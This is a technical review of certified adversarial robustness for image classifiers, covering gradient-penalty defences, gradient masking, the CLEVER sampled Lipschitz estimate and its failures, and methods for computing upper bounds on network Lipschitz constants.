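Obtaining a guarantee requires bounding the trained classifier's slopes over a ball and applying the theorem. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for kernel methods with a Gaussian kernel and for networks with one hidden layer. They write that the same technique works in principle for more layers, but that the computation needed grows rapidly because nearly every path through the network must be treated separately.

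### The 2017 experiments

Hein and Andriushchenko bounded each classifier's robustness in the 2-norm, from below with certified radii from the theorem and from above with the distortions found by the linear-approximation attack. Their results for kernel methods on MNIST, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, were as follows.

| Training | Test error | Average attack distortion | Average certified radius |
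|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard kernel penalty | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty gave the lowest test error and the largest attack distortion, 63% above that of the standard penalty, but its average certified radius was 22% smaller. The true average radius lies between the certified radius and the attack distortion, which differ by a factor of about 70 for the Cross-Lipschitz classifier, so we can't tell from the table which classifier is more robust. Hein and Andriushchenko blame their loose bound for kernels, which limits each term of a large sum separately. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a tighter bound. The bound also took so much computation that they evaluated it only for the best setting of each method.

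The neural networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the Cross-Lipschitz penalty with two standard ways to regularise a network: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained each kind of network on plain images, on randomly altered images (data augmentation), and on a mixture that included adversarial examples (adversarial training). For every method they tried two learning rates and four penalty strengths. They plotted the results but did not tabulate them, so the comparisons below give no numbers.

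On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz networks had larger attack distortions and larger certified radii than the other networks, with similar or lower test error. Adversarial training also raised both measures of robustness, while data augmentation raised neither. Larger certified radii are stronger evidence of robustness than larger attack distortions alone, because certified radii don't depend on the strength of an attack.

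On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the Cross-Lipschitz networks did well on test error and attack distortion, but their certified radii were not significantly larger. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that such a simple network classifies these photographs too poorly for any penalty to show its effect. On a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty gave larger attack distortions than weight decay, but dropout matched it on distortion and had a much lower test error.

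For one MNIST image of a 1, the attack needed a perturbation of size 1.2 to change the predicted label under weight decay, 1.1 under dropout and 2.6 under the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. The first two altered images still clearly show a 1. The third looks like something between a 1 and an 8, and the network classifies it as an 8, as a person might. A radius that large may include images whose correct label has changed.

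### Real and apparent robustness

Attack distortions are hard to interpret for networks trained with a gradient penalty, because most strong attacks follow gradients. If a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without moving the label boundary, the attack fails and the distortion overstates the radius. This is gradient masking, and a penalty that shrinks gradients at the data points may well cause it.

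Most input-gradient penalties act on the loss and not on the logits. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea to the "double backpropagation" of Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. They add λ‖∇L(x)‖₂² to the training objective, where L is the cross-entropy loss. For a correctly classified input, the gradient of this loss is

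∇L(x) = −Σ_j p_j(x) ∇g_j(x),

where the sum runs over the rival classes and p_j is the softmax probability of rival j. The loss can therefore be flat for two different reasons. The margin functions may be flat, which is a sign of robustness, or the network may be so confident that every p_j is nearly zero.

At an input with a gap of 1 and a margin slope of 0.2, the loss has a slope of 0.054. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the gap to 10 and the margin slope to 2, which leaves the radius unchanged but reduces the slope of the loss to 0.00009. The loss-gradient penalty at this input falls by a factor of about 350,000, whereas the Cross-Lipschitz penalty rises by a factor of 100. At a misclassified input the multiplication makes the loss steeper, so misclassified training examples discourage lowering the loss-gradient penalty this way.

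Defensive distillation, another defence that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested, does exploit overconfidence, though unintentionally. It divides the logits by 50 during training but not afterwards, so the softmax then receives logits 50 times as large as those it was trained on. On two of three image datasets, the distilled networks' gradients were so close to zero that an attack based on a single gradient step left the images unchanged, but images altered to fool other networks still fooled the distilled ones.

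The networks with a loss-gradient penalty, by contrast, were the most resistant to strong perturbations made against other networks. They also generally did better than adversarially trained networks when perturbations were larger than those used in adversarial training. This resistance cannot come from masking, because the attacker never used the defended network's gradients. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable when the attacker could use the gradients of the network under attack, so their robustness was mostly limited to attackers without access to the network. Images made to fool them also fooled every other network. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on one dataset, photographs of house numbers, against both direct attacks and attacks transferred from ordinary networks.

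*Busting the Paper Ballot (2025)* confirms that apparent robustness is still a problem, although it concerns networks without gradient penalties. Several of the image classifiers it tested on voting data seemed more robust after training than they were, because their confidence had reached 100% and limited numerical precision turned the gradients that the attack needed into zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, a logit gap of 110 leaves the rival class with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which the computer stores as zero. A modified attack loss based on differences of logits fixed this. On one network, the strength of the attack also failed to rise steadily with the size of the permitted perturbation, which is a warning sign because a larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

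*Keep It Real (2025)* tests a different defence, which compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. As a control, it replaces the gradient in the attack with random noise. For one compression model, the noise worked about as well as the gradient, which suggests that the gradient contained little useful information and that the robustness was only apparent. The same control would work for a network trained with a gradient penalty.

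These checks matter most for the deep networks in the 2017 work. On CIFAR-10, Hein and Andriushchenko's 32-layer residual networks needed perturbations two to three times as large under the Cross-Lipschitz penalty as under weight decay or dropout, though their test error was slightly higher. They had no method for certifying networks of that depth, so the only evidence is the size of the distortions found by an attack that starts from the gradients that the penalty reduces. Some of the improvement may be real, as it probably was for the shallow MNIST networks, but we can't tell how much from the distortions alone. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations (2018)* contrasts such penalties with the approach of Raghunathan and colleagues, who minimise an upper bound based on the largest gradient in a ball around each training input, and so limit the quantity that a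 certificate needs.

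## Estimating the local Lipschitz constant by sampling: the CLEVER score and its failures

A single gradient gives the slope only at the input, so an obvious remedy is to compute gradients at many points around it and divide the logit gap by the largest norm found. Weng and colleagues based the best-known sampled estimate, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), on this idea. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope in a ball, the quantity the theorem requires, and runs on networks far too large for exact methods. But because the score is an estimate, it can exceed the robustness radius, as it did on several networks in the original experiments.

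### How the score works

The score for an input x and one rival class j takes six steps:

1. Choose a norm and a ball radius R, and draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball around x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin function g_j and take its dual norm.
3. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, described below, to the batch maxima. This distribution has an end-point, a value that it never exceeds, and the fitted end-point is the estimate of the local cross-Lipschitz constant.
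6. Divide the gap g_j(x) by the end-point. The score is this quotient or R, whichever is smaller.

An input's overall score is its smallest score over all rivals. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points and R = 5 in all their experiments, or 512,000 gradients per rival. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, two image classifiers for the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. At those speeds, 500 batches for one image and one rival would take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

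The method works well on the small network. With R = 2, the ball around x = 0 runs from −2 to 2, and the steep part from 0.5 to 2 covers 37.5% of it. In practice, every batch of 1,024 points will include some with slope 2.2. The estimated constant is then 2.2 and the score is 0.4545, which equals the certified radius from the global constant and is below the true radius of 0.909.

### The extreme value theorem

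Taking the largest of all 512,000 gradient norms would be simpler than fitting a distribution, but the result can be well below the true maximum if points with large gradients are rare. Suppose gradient norms range from 0 to 1 and the chance of exceeding y is (1 − y)¹⁰. The largest of 1,024 norms is then typically about 0.5, and the largest of 512,000 about 0.73. A fit that uses the spread of the batch maxima to estimate their upper limit could, in principle, recover the true maximum of 1.

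The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes such a fit reasonable. It does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution, and shift and rescale it as n grows. If the result settles into a distribution that is not concentrated on a single value, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end-point. The probability that a reverse Weibull variable is at most y is

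exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where a is the end-point, b sets the scale and c the shape. Gradient norms in a ball cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues chose this family and interpreted a as the constant.

That step has two gaps. First, the rescaled maxima of a bounded variable do not always converge to a reverse Weibull distribution. For a variable bounded above by 1, if the probability of exceeding y falls as fast as exp(−1/(1 − y)) when y approaches 1, they converge to a Gumbel distribution, which has no finite endpoint to read off.

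The other gap concerns ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, one for each region in which the same units are active. Three hidden units acting on two inputs, for example, can divide the plane into at most seven regions. Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many linear regions, so the same holds for them. If the steepest region takes up any volume in the ball, the probability that the batch maximum equals the steepest slope approaches 1 as the batches grow. The limiting distribution is then a single value, a case the theorem excludes. A large network has so many regions that its gradient norms may look continuous at any practical sample size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the fit is appropriate.

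### What a good fit can show

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects a fit if, at any value, the share of batch maxima below that value differs too much from the share the fitted distribution predicts. At a significance level of 0.05, the fit passed for 93.3% to 100% of images, depending on the network, the norm and the rival class.

A rejection would have shown that the reverse Weibull family was wrong, but acceptance is weaker evidence that it is right. These acceptance rates are also higher than a correct model alone would explain. Even with the right distribution fixed in advance, the test would have rejected about 5% of images by chance. For most of the networks it rejected almost none, probably because the parameters were fitted to the same 500 numbers used in the test.

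The test is also insensitive to rare steep points. With 500 batch maxima, it rejects a distribution fixed in advance only if the difference is at least about six percentage points. A steep region that one sample in 100,000 reaches would affect about five of the 500 batches, or one percentage point, and a region that no sample reaches would have no effect.

### The older method based on slopes between points

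Before CLEVER, Wood and Zhang (1996) used extreme value theory to estimate Lipschitz constants for functions of one variable in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. According to Weng and colleagues, Wood and Zhang sampled pairs of points and calculated the slope between each pair, whereas CLEVER uses the gradient at each point.

Sampling gradients and sampling slopes between random points both work when the function has one input. With many inputs, slopes between random points are much less useful than gradients, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the steepest one. For a linear function of 784 inputs, the slope between two random points is typically about 1/28 of the maximum slope. Even the largest slope among 512,000 random pairs would be only about a sixth of the maximum, whereas a single gradient would give the maximum exactly.

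The estimates were also too large in experiments. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a randomly chosen rival class, the slope-based estimate of the radius averaged 2.497 in the 2-norm, although an attack had changed the label at an average distance of 0.372. For one MNIST network, the estimate reached 52 before it was capped at R.

### Scores that exceed an attack distortion

If an attack succeeds with a distortion smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is not a lower bound on the robustness radius. This check does not require knowing the true radius.

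Weng and colleagues compared their score with two attacks on 11 networks. The table shows some of the average results in the 2-norm against the stronger attack in that norm, an iterative optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner. The attack had to make the network predict a specific class, which was either random, the runner-up or the one with the lowest predicted probability.

| Network | Target class | Attack distortion | CLEVER score |
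|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Random | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| Convolutional with bounded ReLU, MNIST | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| Convolutional with bounded ReLU, MNIST | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | Runner-up | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |

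In the last four rows the average score is larger than the average distortion. Both averages cover the same images, so at least one image in each row must have a score above its own radius. The worst case is the small CIFAR-10 network, whose average score is 2.3 times the average distance at which the attack succeeded. Its average score stays between 0.597 and 0.620 for all three kinds of target, while the average distortion falls from 1.123 for the least likely class to 0.262 for the runner-up.

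An acceptable average can also include errors on individual images. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distortion for 25% of images with the least likely class as the target, 23% with a random class and 15% with the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the share was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small for Inception-v3. These percentages are minimum failure rates, because a score can exceed the radius without exceeding the distortion. In the ∞-norm, no ImageNet score exceeded the distortion, but the scores were much looser. With a random target, they averaged at most a fifth of the smallest distortion found.

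The bounded ReLU results cast doubt on using the score to compare networks. A bounded ReLU stops increasing at a fixed upper limit, and some researchers had proposed it as a defence. On MNIST it more than doubled the average score for a random target, from 1.227 to 2.565, while the attack distortion fell slightly, from 2.005 to 1.923. The score probably rose because the unit's slope is zero above its limit, so the sampled gradients are small wherever many units are saturated. The score for this network was also still changing with the number of batches, unlike the scores for most of the others.

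### Why random points miss the steep part

Adding 783 inputs that the small network ignores gives it as many inputs as an MNIST image has pixels. Its output still depends only on x₁, and its true radius at the origin is still 0.909. But CLEVER now fails, because the steep region, where x₁ is above 0.5, is a tiny fraction of the ball it samples from.

In the 2-norm, a random point from a ball in 784 dimensions is almost certainly near the surface, but its distance from the centre is spread over all the coordinates. With R = 2, a single coordinate has a standard deviation of 2/√786, or 0.071. Reaching x₁ = 0.5 requires a deviation of seven standard deviations, which happens for about one point in 1.8 trillion. All 512,000 samples will almost certainly have slope 0.2. The quotient is then 5, which the cap reduces to a score of 2.0, more than twice the true radius.

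| Inputs | R | Share of the ball where the slope is 2.2 | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37.5% | 0.45 |
| 784 | 2 | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 2.0 |
| 784 | 5 | 1 in 400 | 0.45 or less |
| 3,072 | 5 | 1 in 73 million | 5.0 |

An adversary, unlike a random sampler, can choose to put the entire perturbation into x₁ and reach the steep part at a distance of 0.5. The numbers are the same if the network instead depends on a weighted sum of all the pixels, with a weight vector of 2-norm 1, because a 2-norm ball has the same shape in every direction.

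The usual check for convergence doesn't detect the problem. Weng and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of batches, doubling it, and stopping when the score no longer changes. With 784 inputs and R = 2, the score would be 2.0 after 50, 500 or 500,000 batches. It would take about 1.2 trillion samples to have an even chance of finding a single steep point.

The third row of the table shows that a larger ball can help, because its points are more spread out along every coordinate. But a larger ball also moves the samples away from the input. With R = 5 and 784 input dimensions, only about one point in 7.6 million is closer to the centre than 4.9, so probably none of the 512,000 samples is. On the MNIST networks in the table of attack results, labels changed at average distances between about 1.1 and 2.4. The score for those networks therefore relies on slopes measured well beyond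 the label boundary, which may be steeper or flatter than the slopes between the input and the boundary.

The example is an extreme case because its slope changes in only one direction. A trained network has thousands of units that switch on and off in many directions, and random points will cross some of the boundaries where they switch. Experiments are therefore needed to find how far a score overstates a real network's radius. Comparing scores with attacks gives only a partial answer, and comparing sampled constants with exact ones is possible only for small networks.

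### More samples, confidence bounds and safety margins

Theory confirms that when the estimate comes from slopes between pairs of random points, the required number of samples grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) shows that, in the worst case, the probability that no pair gives a good estimate is at most 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where n is the number of samples, d is the number of inputs, δ sets the tolerated error and κ is a constant that depends on d. Halving δ without weakening the bound takes 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, which is twice as many for one input, about 500,000 times as many for ten, and about 10⁴⁷² times as many for 784.

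*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that samples can give a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant, a number that the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability, but not an upper bound, which a certificate needs. Lowering the confidence level raises this number, so it exceeds the true constant more often, but dividing a logit gap by it still doesn't give a certified radius.

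Another common idea is to multiply the largest observed slope by a safety factor. *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization* (Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, 1992) studies methods that use such a multiple to search for the highest or lowest point of a function. It describes a class of functions of one variable for which these methods miss the optimum however large the multiple is. The example with 784 inputs shows the same difficulty. The steep slope there is 2.2 and the sampled one is 0.2, so a factor of 11 would correct the estimate. If the steep slope were 220, the samples would be identical but the factor would have to be 1,100.

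### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the score can fail for every input at once. He summarised the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The staircase rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/c, where c might be 255, so the network behaves almost as before. But the rounding makes the gradient zero at almost every point, so all the sampled gradient norms are zero and the network appears to be constant.

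Placing a staircase with c = 255 in front of the small network lowers the true radius only from 0.909 to 0.906. But the estimated constant is 0, so the quotient is infinite and the score equals R for any choice of R.

A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so one could object that the score doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. Narrowing the ramps can make the probability of sampling a point on one as small as desired.

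The counterexample works only if the ramps are extremely narrow. In his illustration, each ramp takes up a fifth of a step. With a single input, four samples in five would have zero slope. But in an image with 784 pixels, about 157 pixels would be on ramps at each sample, where the slope is multiplied by five. The sampled gradient norms would be about √5 times as large as without the staircase, and the score would fall. For most runs of 512,000 samples to miss every ramp, the ramps must take up less than about one part in 400 million of each step. With c = 255, they must be less than about 10⁻¹¹ wide, which is finer than the spacing of 32-bit numbers over most of the range from 0 to 1. The counterexample is mathematically correct, but in 32-bit arithmetic the ramps turn back into jumps.

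Goodfellow's second argument is that a computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so every function it computes is either constant or changes in small jumps. Strictly speaking, only a constant function can then meet the conditions of the theorem. This objection applies equally to any certificate computed with rounded numbers, so it is not specific to sampling.

His more practical example is a sigmoid, which maps its input to between 0 and 1. Backpropagation calculates the sigmoid's slope as s(1 − s), where s is its output. In 32-bit arithmetic, s rounds to exactly 1 once the input exceeds about 17, so the computed slope is 0. A network with large weights can push most of its sigmoids into this range. The score would then be high even though a modest perturbation could bring them back out, and the user would get no warning of the error. Goodfellow calls such failures silent. He accepts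 that a user who knows why the gradients vanish may be able to work around the cause and get a reasonable estimate.

These are all forms of gradient masking, which also defeats attacks. Attacks and CLEVER don't always fail in the same cases, because an attack needs the gradient's direction and CLEVER uses only its size. Masking that flattens the function makes both overestimate robustness, but masking that only points the gradient in an unhelpful direction can stop an attack while leaving the norms large, which keeps the CLEVER score low.

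*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports masked networks with large gradients on CIFAR-10. One had been trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack with perturbations of up to 16/255. It classified 77% of images correctly under a single-step attack of size 8/255 but none under a stronger set of attacks. Its average gradient norm was 0.74, compared with 0.02 for a network trained on adversarial examples from a multi-step attack of size 8/255. Gomes measured gradients of the loss at the test images, whereas CLEVER uses gradients of margin functions at random points. The comparison is therefore indirect, but it suggests that some forms of masking would lower the CLEVER score instead of raising it.

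### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for people who know how the network processes its input. Someone with that knowledge can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had developed to break defences that hide gradients. This technique runs the network with the staircase in place but computes the gradient as if the staircase returned its input unchanged. The approximation is reasonable because the staircase's output is close to its input.

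They tested it on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using 100 images, 200 batches of 1,024 points and the 2-norm. Before classification, one version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG.

| Input step | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3 bits per channel | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
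| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Attack distortion, for comparison | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

Adding an input step lowered the scores by 19% to 28%. Without the substitution, the reduction to 3 bits would have made every sampled gradient zero and every score equal to R. The experiment therefore shows that an evaluator who knows the network has a rounding step can avoid the error in the staircase example.

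The substitution doesn't make the score a lower bound, even when the evaluator knows everything about the network. If a staircase that rounds up to whole numbers comes before the small network, an arbitrarily small positive perturbation at x = 0 moves the network's input to 1, where the label is different, so the true radius is 0. With R = 2, the substituted gradients include the slope of 2.2 at 1, and the score is 0.4545. The score is too high because the staircase can turn a tiny change into a full step, while the substituted gradient treats it as having slope 1 everywhere. Reducing a channel to 3 bits creates steps of 32/255, so a perturbation of 1/255 can move a pixel just below a threshold by 32/255.

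In their reply, Weng and colleagues say less about gradient masking that the evaluator has not noticed, but they give two reasons why the score should be safe from it. First, they compute gradients from the logits, which avoids the saturated softmax that made defensive distillation look robust. However, saturated sigmoids inside the network still have computed slopes of zero, even without a softmax at the end. Second, they argue that the random points are likely to lie outside any small region of masked gradients around the input. But a bounded or saturating unit can be flat over much of the ball, so many of the random points may fall where it is flat.

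The reply to Goodfellow states that the method gives a reasonable score unless backpropagation fails, but backpropagation through a saturated unit returns zero without an error. Goodfellow had already accepted that someone who knows the cause of the masking can correct for it, and the reply adds nothing further on this point.

### The second-order score

The reply also introduced a second-order score for networks whose gradients change smoothly, such as those with tanh or softplus units. It uses the curvature formula that turned the gap-over-gradient estimate into a guarantee, and caps the result at R. The guarantee needs a proven bound on the curvature, but the score estimates the largest curvature in the ball by sampling, with the same extreme value method as before.

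Sampling sometimes finds high curvature more easily than steep slopes. Suppose the small network with 784 inputs uses the earlier softplus function, ln(1 + e^(10u))/10, in place of each ReLU, and R is still 2. The steepest of 512,000 sampled points is typically at about x₁ = 0.33, where the slope has risen only to 0.5, so the first-order quotient is about 1.9. The curvature there is already 2.7, about half its maximum, because the function starts to bend before it becomes steep. The largest sampled curvature gives a radius estimate of about 0.79, below the true radius of 0.908.

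The advantage disappears when the bend is sharper. With 100 in place of 10 in the softplus function, the largest sampled curvature is about 0.00001 and both scores equal the cap of 2, although the true radius is still about 0.909. For a ReLU network, the curvature is zero wherever it is defined.

Weng and colleagues compared the first-order and second-order scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10. With a random target class, the first-order score averaged 0.049 and the second-order score 0.036. With the runner-up class as the target, they averaged 0.024 and 0.026. The second-order score was larger for 24% of images with a random target and 82% with the runner-up. All four averages were roughly a quarter of the attack distortions or less.

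### Searching for steep points

One can also search directly for points where the gradient norm is large, instead of sampling at random. Luo and colleagues describe a simple version that maximises the gradient norm over the input with a standard optimiser, such as Adam. They used it to check the Lipschitz constants they had derived for common activation functions.

In the softplus version of the small network, a search finds the steep part that random sampling misses. At the origin, the slope increases in the direction of x₁ and doesn't depend on the other 783 inputs, so each step of the search moves towards the steep part. The search ends with a slope of about 2.2 and a quotient of about 0.45, regardless of the number of inputs.

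However, the search works only where the gradient norm has a usable slope. In a ReLU network, the gradient norm is constant within each linear region, so its gradient is zero and the search cannot start. In the sharper softplus version, the gradient norm at the origin increases at a rate of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too small for an optimiser to use in practice. The search may also stop at a local maximum.

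A search can miss the steepest point, but the largest slope it finds never exceeds the true maximum in the area it covers. Dividing the margin by that slope therefore gives a radius at least as large as the one from the exact constant, and finding a steeper point always improves the estimate. Adding random starting points helps but does not make the method sound.

*Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) proposes a compromise between uniform sampling and search. Its algorithms choose each new sample with upper-confidence-bound policies, which favour places where a steep slope still seems possible given the results so far. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows, but this result does not bound the error after any particular number of samples.

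### How researchers describe these scores now

Estimates from sampling or search are still used as quick measurements. A 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues describes CLEVER as a scalable method that often gives tight empirical estimates but does not provide a formal certificate.

Some papers credit CLEVER with bounds or guarantees that it does not provide. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) cites it as an example of work that aims to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER's estimate, the end-point of a fitted distribution, may be above or below the true constant, so it is not an upper bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists CLEVER among approaches with statistical guarantees, which it defines as those that give a quantitative error bound on their result.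 CLEVER gives no such bound. Its goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value for the shape of the distribution, not a probability that the score is below the robustness radius.

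## Computing upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant

A certificate requires an upper bound on a network's slopes, which sampling and searching don't provide because they only find slopes the network has. Several kinds of algorithm compute such a bound from the network's weights. The one that takes the least computation multiplies together one constant for each layer and works on networks of almost any size. The most exact solves an integer program, which becomes impractical at roughly a hundred hidden units.

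### The product of layer norms

A network is a combination of simple functions, so bounds for the pieces combine into a bound for the whole. Tsuzuku and colleagues give three rules for the 2-norm. If f and g have Lipschitz constants of at most L₁ and L₂, then

- the composition f(g(x)) has a constant of at most L₁L₂,
- the sum f(x) + g(x) has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂,
- the concatenation, which lists the outputs of both, has a constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

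The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Biases don't affect it. A layer of ReLUs has constant 1. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a plain feedforward ReLU network.

In the small network, the input weights (1, −1, 1) have norm 1.732 and the output weights (−0.2, 0.2, −2) have norm 2.020. Their product is 3.50, which gives a certified radius of 0.286. The exact global constant, 2.2, gives a radius of 0.4545.

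The product is too large for two reasons. First, it is exact only if the first layer's output points in the direction that the second layer stretches most, but (1, −1, 1) and (−0.2, 0.2, −2) are only partly aligned. Even with all three units on, the slope would be −0.2 − 0.2 − 2 = −2.4. Second, the first two units are never on together, so the steepest slope is −2.2.

SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman proposed in 2018, corrects for the misalignment. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it finds the closest alignment possible under any pattern of active units. On the small network it gives 2.4. Virmaux and Scaman also show that if the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers were independent and random, each pair of wide layers would shrink the product by a factor of about π, or about 30,000 over ten layers. Trained layers are not independent, so the real correction is different. Shi,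 Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that SeqLip's approximated bounds are not guaranteed.

Activation functions other than the ReLU need their own Lipschitz constants. Luo and colleagues derive 1/4 for the sigmoid, which some earlier work had put at 1. Using 1 still gives a valid upper bound, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times larger than necessary. Using too small a constant can make a certificate invalid. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so using 1 for twelve GELU layers would make the product about 4.3 times too small.

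Convolutions are linear, but their weight matrices are huge because the same small kernel acts at every position in the image. Tsuzuku and colleagues reshape the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and show that the convolution's spectral norm is at most √n times that matrix's norm, where n is the largest number of windows that contain any one input value. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, √n is 3. The same counting argument applies to max pooling, whose Lipschitz constant is 1 for non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows and at most 2 for 2 × 2 windows that move one pixel at a time.

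Batch normalisation rescales each channel by a fixed number after training, so it is linear too. Combining it with the preceding convolution gives a tighter bound than multiplying the two norms. For example, if the first layer multiplies two channels by 10 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, the product of their norms is 10, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so their combined norm is 1.

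A residual block adds its input x to the output of an inner function φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(φ). Ten consecutive blocks with Lip(φ) = 1 have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is exact if every φ is the identity. Luo and colleagues bound the constant of any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products. For networks that split into consecutive parts, they also give a formula that multiplies the bounds for the parts, which they describe as much tighter. But if the bound for each part is a sum over paths, multiplying out the parts gives the same total, so the formula only saves computation.

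Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate the product during training, which adds about as much computation as one extra example per batch. After training, the product needs to be computed only once, because the same global bound applies to every input. Their procedure approximates spectral norms iteratively, and a later section explains how this approximation can invalidate a certificate.

### Dropping the units that stay off

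A global bound has to allow for every pattern of active units, but a local bound can exclude some patterns because many units cannot change state inside a small ball.

The input to a first-layer unit with weights u and bias b is ⟨u, x⟩ + b. Within distance R of x, this input can change by at most R‖u‖_q in either direction. If the resulting interval is entirely negative, the unit is off throughout the ball and contributes nothing to the slope. If it is entirely positive, the unit is on throughout the ball and acts as a linear function.

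At x = 0 with R = 0.5, the third unit of the small network receives an input between −1 and 0, so it never switches on. Without it, the input weights are (1, −1) and the output weights are (−0.2, 0.2). The product of their norms gives the bound 1.414 × 0.283 = 0.4. Dividing the gap by 0.4 gives 2.5, which is capped at R, so the certified radius is 0.5. The bound is still twice the true local slope of 0.2, but the exact constant would give the same certified radius because of the cap.

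Hein and Andriushchenko gave a formula of this kind in 2017 for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function σ whose slope σ′ never decreases, such as softplus. The slope of hidden unit r then lies between

s_r⁻ = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ − R‖u_r‖₂) and s_r⁺ = σ′(⟨u_r, x⟩ + R‖u_r‖₂).

The squared 2-norm of the margin function's gradient is a sum over all pairs of hidden units r and m. Each term is a fixed number β_rm = (w_jr − w_cr)(w_jm − w_cm)⟨u_r, u_m⟩ times the slopes of the two units. Taking the largest slopes where β_rm is positive and the smallest where it is negative gives

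L_j(R)² ≤ Σ_{r,m} [max(β_rm, 0) s_r⁺ s_m⁺ + min(β_rm, 0) s_r⁻ s_m⁻].

The bound is loose because it allows a unit to take its largest slope in one term and its smallest in another, although the unit has only one slope at any point. For the softplus version of the small network, with the biases included, the best choice of R gives a certified radius of 0.57, while the true radius is 0.908. A network with 1,024 hidden units has about a million pairs of units, which is manageable.

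### Bounding the gradient one coordinate at a time

Fast-Lip, from the 2018 paper *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, bounds each coordinate of the gradient separately. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope of the output with respect to input feature k is a sum over the active units, and each unit's term is its output weight times its input weight for feature k. Fast-Lip sorts the terms into three groups:

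- C is the sum over units that are always on.
- U is the sum of the positive terms from units whose state is uncertain.
- L is the sum of the negative terms from those same units.

Whatever the states of the uncertain units, the slope lies between C + L and C + U, so its size is at most the larger of |C + L| and |C + U|. The dual norm of these coordinate bounds is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. When R = 0.5, the small network has C = 0, U = 0 and L = −0.4, so the bound is again 0.4. When R = 0.6, the third unit becomes uncertain and the bound rises to 2.4.

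Bounding each coordinate of the gradient separately can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the gradient of a margin function is (3, 0) in one part of the ball and (0, 4) in the rest. The Lipschitz constant is 4 for perturbations measured in any p-norm, but the coordinate bounds of 3 and 4 combine to 5 for the 2-norm and 7 for the ∞-norm.

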